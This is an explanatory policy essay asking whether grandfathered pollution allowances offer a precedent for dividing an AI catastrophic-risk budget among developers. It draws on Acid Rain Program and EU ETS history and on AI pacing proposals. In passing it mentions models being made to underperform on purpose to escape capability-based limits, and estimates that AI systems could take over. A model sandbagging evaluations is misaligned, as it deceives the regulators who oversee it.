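# Grandfathered emission allowances as a precedent for AI developers' shares of catastrophic risk

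## Emission caps and catastrophic AI risk budgets

In environmental policy, grandfathering means giving existing polluters free permits to pollute in proportion to their past activity. Governments used it, or similar rules, when they launched two of the best-known emissions trading systems. The US Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, limits sulfur dioxide from power plants. The European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005, limits mainly carbon dioxide from power plants and heavy industry.

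AI governance could face the same problem of dividing a total among firms. Some researchers think that the development of very capable AI could end in catastrophe, up to human extinction, and a few have proposed that the law limit the probability of that outcome. A government that set such a limit would have to divide the allowed risk among developers, and one option would be to base each developer's share on its existing activity. All the evidence on how such a division works comes from pollution, so applying it to AI is inference.

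### Caps, allowances and the ways to issue them

A cap is a fixed limit on the total emissions of all covered polluters in a period. The regulator divides the cap into allowances, each of which permits one unit of emissions. Under US federal regulations, an Acid Rain Program allowance covers up to one ton of sulfur dioxide, emitted in the year the allowance was issued for or any later year. In the EU ETS, the unit is a tonne of carbon dioxide. After each year, every polluter must hold enough allowances to cover its emissions. If the regulator measures emissions well and punishes shortfalls, total emissions stay within the number of allowances issued, whoever holds them.

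Trading lets polluters buy and sell allowances. Suppose one power plant can cut its emissions for $200 a ton, another would have to spend $600, and an allowance costs $400. The first plant gains $200 by cutting one ton more than it has to and selling the spare allowance. The second gains $200 by buying that allowance instead of cutting. The trade leaves total emissions unchanged, and the reduction costs $400 less. Banking lets polluters save unused allowances for later years. Emissions in a single year can then exceed the allowances issued that year, but total emissions since the program began cannot exceed the total allowances issued so far.

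None of this settles who receives the allowances in the first place. Governments have used three main methods, which World Bank and ICAP's *Emissions Trading in Practice* (2021), a handbook for officials who design such systems, compares at length. (ICAP is the International Carbon Action Partnership, a forum for governments with carbon markets.)

Under grandfathering ("grandparenting" in the handbook), each polluter receives free allowances in proportion to its activity in a fixed past period, the baseline. Polluters active in that period are incumbents, and those that start later are entrants.

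Under benchmarking, producers also receive allowances for free, but the regulator calculates each producer's allocation by multiplying its output by the same standard emission rate. In the handbook's example, the standard is 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per unit of output and an allowance costs $100. A firm that emits 1 tonne per unit is 0.3 allowances short and pays $30 per unit, while a firm that emits 0.5 tonnes per unit has 0.2 allowances to spare, worth $20.

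The remaining method is auctioning, in which the government sells the allowances to incumbents and entrants on the same terms and keeps the revenue. It usually takes sealed bids and charges every winning bidder the same price.

Grandfathering is the easiest of these allocation methods to start with, because the regulator needs only a record of past emissions and no data on output. But the World Bank and ICAP recommend it only as a temporary measure while a government collects data for benchmarks or prepares for auctions.

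### The two programs

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut yearly sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the program. According to the overview in EPA's *Acid Rain Program*, Phase I began in 1995 with 263 generating units at 110 power plants, most of them coal-burning, in 21 eastern and midwestern states. Another 182 units soon joined. Phase II began in 2000 and extended the program to more than 2,000 units, including smaller ones that burned coal, oil or gas. The final cap, in force from 2010, was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what the power sector had emitted in 1980.

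Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, the Environmental Protection Agency issues nearly all allowances "without cost to the recipient", in amounts based on each unit's past fuel use and set emission rates. Owners may trade or bank allowances but may not use them before the year for which they were issued. Most new units receive none and must obtain them from other holders. The statute defines an allowance as a limited authorization to emit sulfur dioxide, not a property right, and Congress kept the power to limit or end it.

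The EU ETS was the first international system of this kind. The European Commission describes Phase 1, from 2005 to 2007, as a pilot for "learning by doing". It covered only carbon dioxide from power generators and energy-intensive industries. Each member state set its own national cap and gave away almost all the allowances, and companies paid a penalty of €40 for each tonne their allowances did not cover. Companies could not carry Phase 1 allowances into Phase 2, which ran from 2008 to 2012. For Phase 2, governments lowered the cap to about 6.5% below the 2005 level and raised the penalty to €100. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway joined, and some countries added nitrous oxide from nitric acid production. Governments still gave away around 90% of the allowances. A single EU-wide cap did not replace the national ones until 2013, when auctioning also became the default.

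### A ceiling on the risk from each AI company

A risk budget limits the total probability of catastrophe that AI development may cause in a period, as an emission cap limits total emissions. A risk share is the part of the budget that one developer may use.

The closest thing to a worked-out proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who study the arrival of very capable AI. The post lists four ways the US government could slow the most advanced AI development. Three act on things that auditors can check fairly directly, such as how a company divides its computing power between research and customers. The fourth would limit risk itself. The Project calls this its best guess at the ideal regime, but warns that it needs more preparation and that a careless version could do harm.

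Under this limit, the government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as an employee. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk (the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control) that each company's operations will create over a coming period. A company's official figure would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company. The government would then set a ceiling. The Project's suggested wording is "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month".

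The 1% comes from an example, and the Project says it is highly uncertain about the inputs. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to progress from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Moving at that speed would carry a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take over. With the assessors in place, the chance might fall to around 40%, with the United States still ahead of China. Spread over three leading companies, 40% averages roughly 1% per company per month. The Project would set the actual ceiling above this average, since the early months would probably be safer than the late ones. It also concedes that the number is large compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that the US aviation regulator allows.

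The Project's 40% figure can be roughly reproduced with a calculation that is not the Project's own. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is 0.99^54, or 58.1%. The total risk is therefore 41.9%.

If a fourth company reached the frontier and obeyed the same 1% monthly ceiling, there would be 72 company-months, and the total risk would rise from 41.9% to 51.5% without any company breaking a rule. To hold the total at 41.9%, the regulator would have to lower every company's ceiling to about 0.75% a month. A longer transition would also raise the total. The 18-month figure assumes full-speed development, but the regime is meant to slow it down. If the transition took 30 months, three companies at 1% would reach a total of 59.5%.

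Assuming that companies fail independently probably overstates how much risk a fourth company adds, because leading developers use similar methods and could fail for the same reason. If in any month either all of them failed or none did, extra companies would add no risk, and a 1% monthly risk would come to 16.5% over 18 months however many companies there were. The truth presumably lies between independence and this extreme, in which case the total risk grows with each new company.

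A ceiling per company limits what each company may do, but the total risk still depends on how many companies there are and how long they operate. A risk budget fixes the total, as Congress did for sulfur dioxide, and someone then has to divide it among the companies. The Project did not need a rule for dividing a total because it gave every company the same ceiling, whatever its size or history.

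### Measuring risk, or capping compute instead

A risk budget also needs a figure for each developer's risk, and this is where the comparison with a smokestack is weakest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of catastrophic outcomes from 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability above 10% for five of the 24. Their combined estimates matched those on forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. The estimates also cover the whole world and use a broader definition of catastrophe than extinction or takeover, while a regulator would need narrower estimates for each company. A tenfold error could make a developer that is well inside its share appear far outside it.

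The companies do not supply such numbers either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' published safety policies, and almost all of the companies scored below 10% on defining how much risk is acceptable. None expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. The AI Futures Project's scheme would require quantitative risk estimates, and the project itself points out that an existing outside review by the nonprofit evaluator METR contains none.

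Compute is much easier to count than catastrophic risk, and several proposals would cap it. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph (2026) suggested that a regulator identify high-stakes training runs and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for the compute they use. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier for each developer, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. In a hypothetical example, a run of 100 units would require 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 at 1.5. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

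Christoph cautions that "compute is not harm", and his permits are not risk allowances, though they could come close. If the multiplier exactly equaled a developer's risk per unit of compute, each permit would represent a fixed amount of risk, and the number of permits would be a risk budget. Setting the multiplier would then raise the same problem of measuring risk. Christoph mentions auctioning the permits, which could fund auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them, but does not discuss free shares for existing developers.

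"Plan A", the AI Futures Project's preferred international scenario, also allocates permits by sale. As quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries in that scenario cap their total production of robots and compute, sell the permits to the highest bidder and allow free trade in them. More recently, two of the Project's members, Larsen and Dean (2026), proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that auditors verify how companies use their compute and that a limit, for instance 15%, apply to the share used to make models more capable. Because the limit is a percentage of each company's own compute, the total is again not fixed, and a company that buys more chips may do more research.

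One AI proposal does include free allowances, though its purpose is to reward energy efficiency. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose giving companies free, tradable and bankable "AI Allowances" for the electricity that their models use in serving customers. They favor free allowances because they expect companies to move abroad if charged for them. They would benchmark each company's allocation on its own computing, so a company that computes more would receive more.

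No government has set an AI risk budget or issued AI risk allowances. The White House and some of the leading AI companies have released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that points toward self-regulation.

### Four developers under one cap

To see what a sharing rule would do, suppose three developers, A, B and C, are active in the baseline period, and a fourth, D, plans to enter but has no past activity. A developer's frontier activity, meaning its work on the most capable models, can be measured by the compute it uses or by the risk that assessors attribute to it. One unit of risk is 0.01 percentage points of probability per year, so A's 150 units are a 1.5% chance of catastrophe in a year.

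| Developer | Compute in the baseline period | Yearly risk in the baseline period |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 150 |
| B | 30 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

The government sets a risk budget of 100 units, a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, which is half the risk the three incumbents now impose. Adding the companies' risks is accurate enough at this scale, since the exact total for A, B and C is 199.2 units rather than 200 if the risks are independent. Addition is inaccurate for larger totals. A risk of 1% a month over 54 company-months adds up to 54%, but the true figure is 41.9%. The example generously assumes that the assessors' numbers are right and that the government can enforce the limit.

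Even so, the division is contentious. The incumbents together have to give up 100 units before D has begun, and any share for D comes out of the same 100. A also creates three units of risk per unit of compute, while B and C each create one, so A would get a much larger share if shares were based on past risk rather than past compute.

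## Which past activity earns a share

Allocation "by historical emissions" can refer to several rules that reward different things. The Acid Rain Program's main formula allocated allowances by past fuel consumption rather than past emissions, so a dirty plant and a cleaner one that had burned the same amount of fuel received the same number. Many European governments did use emissions, often recent ones, which gave plant owners a reason to keep emitting. An AI risk budget could follow either model, and the choice matters most to developers that have already made their work safer.

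### The Acid Rain formula

The U.S. Code defines a generating unit's baseline as its average annual fuel use from 1985 to 1987, measured in mmBtu (millions of British thermal units). EPA could take these figures from forms that utilities had already filed with the Department of Energy. It could also leave out shutdowns of four months or longer and, if an owner asked, adjust for accidents that had caused long outages.

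EPA calculates a unit's yearly allowances by multiplying its baseline by a standard emission rate, in pounds of sulfur dioxide per mmBtu, and dividing by 2,000 to convert pounds to tons. The U.S. Code's *Phase II sulfur dioxide requirements* set the rate at 1.2 pounds for most large units that emitted at that rate or higher in 1985. For Phase I, Congress listed each unit's allowances in a table. The U.S. Code's *Phase I sulfur dioxide requirements* do not give the formula for the table, but they use a rate of 2.5 pounds to calculate how much Phase I would cut emissions, which implies that the allowances were calculated at the same rate.

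For example, a plant that burned 20 million mmBtu a year at 4 pounds per mmBtu emitted 80 million pounds, or 40,000 tons. The formula gives it 25,000 allowances a year in Phase I and 12,000 in Phase II. Unless the plant cut its emissions, its owner would have to buy another 15,000 allowances a year at first and 28,000 later.

A second plant burned the same amount of fuel at 2 pounds and emitted 20,000 tons. Its Phase II allocation was also 12,000, so its owner was only 8,000 allowances short. If Congress had divided the same 24,000 allowances in proportion to past emissions, the dirtier plant would have received 16,000 and the cleaner one 8,000. Under the actual formula, an owner who had switched to low-sulfur coal before 1985 received no fewer allowances for having switched.

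The formula gave more allowances to plants that had burned more fuel. A plant that made the same electricity with 10% less fuel would have received 10,800 Phase II allowances instead of 12,000. The rule is therefore a hybrid. It applies one standard rate to everyone, as benchmarking does, but applies it to fuel burned in a fixed past period rather than to output.

Some exceptions based allowances on a unit's own emission rate, so units with dirtier pasts received more. A coal-burning unit that had emitted between 0.6 and 1.2 pounds received allowances at its 1985 rate (or its legal limit, if lower) plus 20%. With a baseline of 20 million mmBtu, a unit at 0.8 pounds had emitted 8,000 tons and received 9,600 allowances, which was more than it needed but fewer than the 4-pound plant received. Small units owned by small utilities could keep their 1985 rates even above 1.2 pounds. So could units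 that burned mostly lignite, a low-grade coal, in states that met the federal air quality standards.

Congress also made exceptions that had little to do with any formula. It gave units in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio an extra 200,000 allowances a year between them in Phase I, and it set allowances for eleven newer units by name, such as 18,458 for Zimmer 1. From 2000, units from the Phase I table in ten states shared another 50,000 a year. These were added to the 8.9 million limit on ordinary allocations, bringing the final cap to 8.95 million. If the ordinary allocations exceeded their limit, EPA had to reduce them all in proportion, so a larger allocation for one unit could mean smaller ones for the others.

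The president signed the law in November 1990, almost three years after the baseline period ended, so utilities could no longer earn a larger allocation by burning more coal.

### Recent emissions and the incentive to emit

In the EU's first two phases, each government divided its national cap through its own allocation plan rather than a single EU formula, and many of the plans gave plants allowances according to their recent emissions. Governments wrote the Phase 2 plans while Phase 1 was running, so an owner deciding in 2005 whether to cut emissions could not rule out that that year's emissions would count towards the next allocation.

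Recomputing shares from more recent activity is called updating, and owners respond to it as soon as they expect it. Suppose a plant will receive 90% of its average annual Phase 1 emissions in each of the five years of Phase 2. Emitting one extra tonne in one of the three Phase 1 years raises that average by a third of a tonne and the yearly allocation by 0.3 allowances, or 1.5 allowances over Phase 2. If the allowance price stays at €20, and ignoring interest, the extra tonne costs the owner €20 now and earns €30 later, for a profit of €10.

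If the owner thinks there is only a 50% chance of such a rule, the expected gain is €15, which still lowers the net cost of emitting a tonne from €20 to €5. The owner would then turn down a measure that cuts emissions for €10 a tonne, even though an allowance costs twice as much.

As long as the cap is tight, this does not raise total emissions. Owners who expect updating hold on to more allowances, the price rises, and someone else makes a more expensive cut instead. The cap holds but costs more to meet. (If governments also use inflated baselines to set the total, they may issue too many allowances.)

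The EU still updates its free allocations, but now bases the updates on output. Bornstein and Bedi describe the current method as a two-year rolling average with 15% adjustments.

### Dividing an AI risk budget

No regulator has tried either kind of rule on AI, but the four-developer example shows how they differ. The risk budget is 100 units, half of what A, B and C imposed in the baseline period. One rule divides the budget in proportion to past risk. The other uses the Acid Rain formula, which multiplies each developer's past compute by one standard rate, here one unit of risk per unit of compute.

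| Developer | Past risk | Share by past risk | Cut needed | Share by past compute | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 75 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under the past-risk rule, all three incumbents have to halve their risk. B and C already create only a third as much risk per unit of compute as A does, and they may have used up the cheap precautions. A keeps three quarters of the budget and, at its old scale, may still run 1.5 units of risk per unit of compute while B and C have to reach 0.5. Under the compute rule, A has to make the whole cut and B and C can continue as they are. (D, with no past activity, gets nothing either way.)

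The past-risk rule also penalizes developers for taking precautions early. If B had halved its risk to 15 before the baseline period, its share would have been 8 instead of 15. If it had let its risk double to 60, its share would have been 26. Under the compute rule, B gets 30 in every case.

The compute rule is also biased, because it allots the same risk to every unit of compute. A power plant's emission rate depends mostly on its coal and its pollution controls. A developer's risk per unit of compute depends on its precautions too, but also on how capable its models are, so developer A may be riskier simply because it is ahead. A regulator might want the leader to make the largest cut, but the leader would probably object that it was being penalized for success.

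Timing is a harder problem for AI than it was for coal, because compute at the leading companies grows so fast that an old baseline soon stops reflecting each company's share of current activity. According to Josh You's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending triples each year. If two companies started with equal spending, and one quadrupled it each year while the other tripled it, the first would be spending 2.4 times as much as the second after three years, about the time between the Acid Rain baseline and the Acid Rain law.

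A regulator would therefore feel pressure to update the shares. Suppose it recalculates them each year from the previous year's compute, and B doubles its compute from 30 to 60. B's share rises from 30 to 46 percent, A's falls from 50 to 38 percent, and C's falls from 20 to 15 percent. C loses almost a quarter of its share even though its compute stayed the same. Each developer would have to grow as fast as the others to keep its share, so a policy meant to slow the race would give them all another reason to add compute.

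A fixed baseline avoids this only if it ends before any of the companies expect it. The leading companies were openly discussing limits on frontier development by autumn 2026, so the baseline would probably have to end before then.

### Measuring compute, capability and risk

Utilities had reported their fuel use years before it could earn them allowances. AI developers have no comparable public record, so a regulator would have to build the baseline largely from the companies' own data, and each company would want its own figure to be high.

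Compute is the easiest quantity to count, but the total depends on what is included. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the training of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach V3. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), which gives this example, recommends counting everything a project uses, including abandoned versions and the training of teacher models. It would let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material from training data, if they justify each exclusion in an itemized report.

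Those rules guard against undercounting, because current laws place extra duties on developers above a compute threshold. Under grandfathering, a developer gains by overcounting its compute during the baseline period and, if the cap also applies to compute, by undercounting it afterwards. It could label a project capabilities research during the baseline period and safety research later.

The same reversal affects definitions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to escape it. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. That makes sense for a limit, but in a baseline every harmless project that counts earns its owner a larger share.

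Good records would help. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log all its computing jobs, convert different chips to a common unit, and separate capabilities work from everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Their main worries are that a company could do some of its computing elsewhere or misclassify capabilities work. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. In the example, if A overstated its compute by 6%, its share would rise only from 50 to 51.5. But the logs would start only when the system did, so they wouldn't provide the past records that a baseline needs.

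Compute also doesn't account for efficiency gains. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commenter from METR points out that a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from getting more out of each unit of compute. If shares were based on compute, a developer that relies on better algorithms would earn a small share for a powerful model.

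Companies could manipulate a baseline that measured capability, though it might seem a better choice. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The project warns that companies could make their models underperform on purpose to escape tighter limits. During a baseline period, they would instead want the highest score they could get, because it would earn them a larger share, and they could train their models for the tests.

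OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure: how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Researchers call the prediction error "pretraining loss", and a lower figure is better. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss would be easy to game, would miss what models gain from reinforcement learning and could push companies to do more of it.

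Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing limits that every company would observe. To apply such a limit, a regulator only has to tell whether a model is above or below a line. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a regulatory threshold this way, as a comparison between a quantity and a fixed value. A measurement error then matters only for developers near the line. But when a regulator divides a total in proportion to a measurement, every error moves allowances from one developer to another.

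Proportional division also requires a scale with a true zero, which tons of coal and hours of computing have but many capability scores lack. Suppose A, B and C score 160, 150 and 140 on an index whose zero point is arbitrary. Dividing 100 units in proportion gives them 36, 33 and 31. If the index's designers had set every score 130 points lower, the same models would score 30, 20 and 10, and the shares would be 50, 33 and 17. A regulator could choose how to convert scores into shares, but that choice would then determine the outcome instead of past activity.

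Assessed risk is closest to what a risk budget limits, and it is the hardest to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty on a narrower question, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators had extensive access, and METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If assessors allocated risk shares this way, a company that lost out could not check why its rival had received more.

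Errors in estimating past risk can also be much larger than errors in measuring compute. If assessors underestimated A's baseline risk by a factor of ten, at 15 units instead of 150, allocating allowances by past risk would give A 23 units, B 46 and C 31. B and C would hold more allowances than they had ever needed, while A would have to cut its true risk by 85%.

The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and it thinks a hostile government could punish a company more easily through risk assessments than through compute limits that apply equally to all. Basing shares on past risk would also reward companies for looking dangerous. Few companies would argue openly that their own work might kill everyone, if only because of how courts and customers would react, but they could quietly make themselves look more dangerous by delaying safety work until the baseline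 period ended.

Past compute is the closest of these baselines to past fuel use. Auditors can count it, it has a true zero, and it doesn't reward developers for past carelessness, though it does favor those that were large.

### Benchmarking on a company's own computation

Benchmarking is the usual remedy for allocations that reward past pollution, and Bornstein and Bedi choose it for their AI Allowances. They reject grandfathering, arguing that it gives companies less reason to invest in energy-efficient technology and that policymakers prefer other methods. In their formula, a company's allowances equal its output multiplied by a benchmark and by an "assistance factor", which the regulator can leave at 1 or adjust for individual companies.

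A steel mill's output is measured in tonnes of steel. Bornstein and Bedi define an AI company's output as the number of computations it performs to serve users, and the benchmark as the power needed per computation. But computation is an input to an AI service, as coal is to electricity. So a company that needs twice as many computations to give the same answer is counted as having twice the output and receives twice the allowances.

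Larger companies therefore still get larger shares, as Bornstein and Bedi intend. They argue that equal allocations would be unfair to a company like OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, and might force it to limit how many it serves.

The allocation also updates as a company computes more, which weakens the main mathematical result about the scheme, a proof that companies would compute less under it than without it. The proof covers a single year and treats each company's allocation as fixed. Suppose one computation costs $1, and the allowances for it cost a company at the benchmark another $0.50. With a fixed allocation, each additional computation costs that company $1.50, because it must either buy the allowances or forgo selling them.

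If each computation also earns $0.50 worth of free allowances in a later year, the company's cost falls back to $1, ignoring the delay, and it has no reason to compute less. A company that uses 20% less power than the benchmark needs only $0.40 worth of allowances per computation but still earns $0.50 worth. Its cost is $0.90, less than it would pay without the scheme, so it has a reason to compute more.

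Efficient companies still do better than wasteful ones, as Bornstein and Bedi intend, since their aim is efficiency rather than preventing a catastrophe. They exempt the training of new models because they fear that capping it would harm research, but a risk budget could hardly leave training out.

### A percentage of each company's compute

Larsen and Dean propose a percentage cap on capabilities research as a quick way to slow AI development. They don't present it as a way to divide a fixed total, but it does determine how much research each company may do relative to the others.

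Suppose companies A, B and C have 500, 300 and 200 units of compute for all purposes. A 15% cap allows them 75, 45 and 30 units for capabilities research, so the largest company may still do two and a half times as much as the smallest. Larsen and Dean do not discuss this effect. The cap works like a grandfathering rule whose baseline is continually updated to each company's current compute.

It also updates whenever a company buys chips. If B doubled its compute to 600 units, its research limit would rise to 90 and the total for all three companies from 150 to 195. The incentive to buy chips is weaker than in the EU example, because B must find a use for the other 85% of its new chips, most obviously by serving more customers. A company with strong demand would have little trouble doing that.

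The growth of the whole industry matters more. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company before the cap, capabilities research uses 64% of compute. A 15% cap would at first cut the compute for that research by about three quarters. If the company's total compute then grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, capabilities research would have as much compute as before the cap after about 19 months.

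Larsen and Dean do not expect the cap to work for long. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

To hold total research compute constant at that growth rate, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 15% to 6% after one year and to 2.4% after two. It could instead set the limit as an absolute amount, which would not rise when developers bought more chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a hard cap on total research compute, with a progressive tax on amounts below it.

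## When free allowances exceed what is needed

A regulator that sets a cap has to estimate how much companies would emit without one. If the estimate is too high, the regulator may issue more allowances than companies would have used. This is called over-allocation, and it means the cap requires no cuts.

Spare allowances do not prove that it has happened. Suppose a plant receives 100 allowances and emits 80 tonnes. If it would have emitted 80 tonnes without a cap, the 20 spare allowances are pure excess. If it would have emitted 110, the plant has cut 30 tonnes and earned its surplus. The accounts look the same in both cases, because a surplus is the sum of two parts:

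surplus = (allowances − emissions without the cap) + (emissions without the cap − actual emissions)

The first part is over-allocation, which is negative if the cap is tight. The second is abatement, the emissions that the cap prevented. Both depend on what emissions would have been without the cap (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe.

Some critics also call a cap over-allocated when it requires smaller cuts than they wanted. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, recommend reserving the term for allowances that exceed what emissions would have been without the cap, since everyone can agree that those are too many.

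### Europe's first surplus

EU governments set their first caps without verified emissions data, and Bogachev and Venmans (2026) blame this lack of data for substantial over-allocation. The governments relied largely on figures that companies volunteered in a hurry, knowing that the figures would affect their allowances. Officials compared the figures with other records, but companies still had a reason to choose higher estimates when in doubt.

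The first verified emissions figures came out in spring 2006. On April 25, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allocations, and the allowance price fell by about 10%. France, Spain and the Walloon region of Belgium then released theirs. By Friday, April 28, an allowance cost €13.35, down from €29.20 on Monday. Traders had known the size of the cap since mid-2005, so the surprise was how little companies had emitted.

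The EU's plants received 2,087.9 million allowances for 2005 and emitted 2,006.6 million tonnes, which left a surplus of 81.3 million allowances, or 3.9%. The surplus was closer to 8% if it included the allowances that governments had held back for new plants, auctions and other purposes. The price stayed near €15 until late September 2006, then weakened again. In 2007 it fell almost to zero because companies could not use leftover allowances in Phase 2.

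The surplus was very uneven. Lithuania's 100 plants used less than half their allowances, and only three of them ran short. British plants emitted 18% more than their allocation. Across the EU, power and heat producers were about 3% short, while every other major industry had a surplus.

### Excess or abatement

To estimate likely over-allocation, Ellerman and Buchner added up the spare allowances at each country's plants and calculated what fraction remained after covering the shortfalls at its other plants. Almost all remained in Lithuania, and a little under half in Germany. A high fraction suggests over-allocation, because in a working market some plants cut their emissions and sell allowances to others that don't. The countries where more than 60% remained had a combined surplus of about 100 million allowances. Ellerman and Buchner treat this as the maximum over-allocation, since some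 of those plants may have cut emissions or had an unusually slow year.

They estimated abatement separately. Companies had reported emissions of 2,078 million tonnes a year for a period centered roughly on 2002. Economic growth, partly offset by the usual improvement in carbon efficiency, would have raised this to about 2,150 million by 2005. Actual emissions were 2,007 million, which implies a cut of about 144 million tonnes.

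That result depends on the same company figures that may have inflated the caps. If the companies overstated their earlier emissions by about 6%, nearly all of the estimated cut would disappear. Ellerman and Buchner thought a bias that large was unlikely and concluded that abatement was probably between 50 and 200 million tonnes. Even the lower figure would account for more than half of the 2005 surplus. Their later version, *Over-allocation or abatement?* (2008), added a second year of data and found emissions about 3% below allocations over the two years.

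Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, covered all three years of the pilot phase. They used historical industrial emissions to predict what each country would have emitted without the trading system. Their dynamic panel model follows many countries over time and lets each year's emissions depend on earlier ones. They estimated over-allocation of about 280 million allowances and abatement of 247 million tonnes, but also that some emissions were higher than they would have been without the system, by 73 million tonnes in total. They suggest that uncertainty about future policy may be a reason for the increase, which would fit owners expecting their current emissions to earn them allowances later.

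An earlier version of the same study, Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), estimated 376 million excess allowances, 107 million tonnes of abatement and 119 million tonnes of extra emissions, for a net increase of 12 million tonnes under the trading system. The version published two years later estimated that the system lowered total emissions by 174 million tonnes. Both versions found over-allocation, but their estimates of the cap's effect had opposite signs, even though the researchers had verified emissions data.

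### The larger surplus of Phase 2

For Phase 2, governments had verified emissions data to work from and lowered the caps, but the surplus still grew to about two billion allowances by the start of 2013. The European Commission attributes this mainly to the recession that began in 2008, which reduced industrial output and emissions far more than governments had expected.

Offset credits also added to the supply. Companies could hand in credits from emission-cutting projects outside the EU instead of allowances, and they used about a billion credits in Phase 2. Each credit freed one allowance, so in accounting terms the credits equal about half of the surplus.

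The other half arose because emissions stayed below the cap, and it is much harder to divide among causes. Schäfer (2018) reports that researchers attribute the lasting fall in the allowance price to both the recession and support for renewable energy, but this does not show how much each contributed. Whether a recession can cause over-allocation is also debatable. In hindsight, companies received more allowances than they would have needed even without trying to cut emissions. But Ellerman and Buchner argue that a plant that produces less than expected is no more over-allocated than one that produces more than expected is under-allocated, and that adjusting allocations afterwards would weaken the incentive to cut emissions.

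Griebenow, Krüger and Neugart, in *Over-Allocation in the European Emissions Trading System*, blame allocation more directly. They compare electricity producers, which lost their free allowances in 2013, with other industries, which kept theirs. The average power installation held 424,680 fewer allowances than in Phase 2, but its emissions, sales and purchases did not change. They conclude that 64% of the power producers' Phase 2 allocation was excess. The unchanged purchases are better evidence of this than the unchanged emissions, which prove little because a producer has the same reason to cut emissions whether it can sell a spare allowance or has to buy a missing one. Still, the 64% measures the share of allowances producers could lose without changing their behavior, not the excess over what they would have emitted without a cap.

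Phase 2 still had some effect despite the surplus. Companies could save their spare allowances for Phase 3, so the price never fell to zero. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared regulated and unregulated firms among almost 4,000 French manufacturers and estimated that the system cut regulated firms' emissions by 8–12% after Phase 1. Of the studies reviewed in an OECD paper, one found a 30% cut in Norway in Phase 2. Another found no significant effect in Lithuania in the first years, which is unsurprising because almost every plant there had allowances to spare.

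### The Acid Rain allowance bank

The same simple accounting makes the Acid Rain Program look far more over-allocated than Phase 1 of the EU system. The yearly totals, in millions, come from EPA's *1999 Compliance Report* (2000).

| Year | Allowances issued | Tons emitted | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8.74 | 5.30 | 3.44 |
| 1996 | 8.30 | 5.44 | 2.86 |
| 1997 | 7.15 | 5.47 | 1.68 |
| 1998 | 6.95 | 5.29 | 1.66 |
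| 1999 | 6.99 | 4.94 | 2.05 |
| Total | 38.13 | 26.44 | 11.69 |

Utilities left about 30% of their Phase I allowances unused. After rounding and small deductions, they carried 11.62 million into Phase II.

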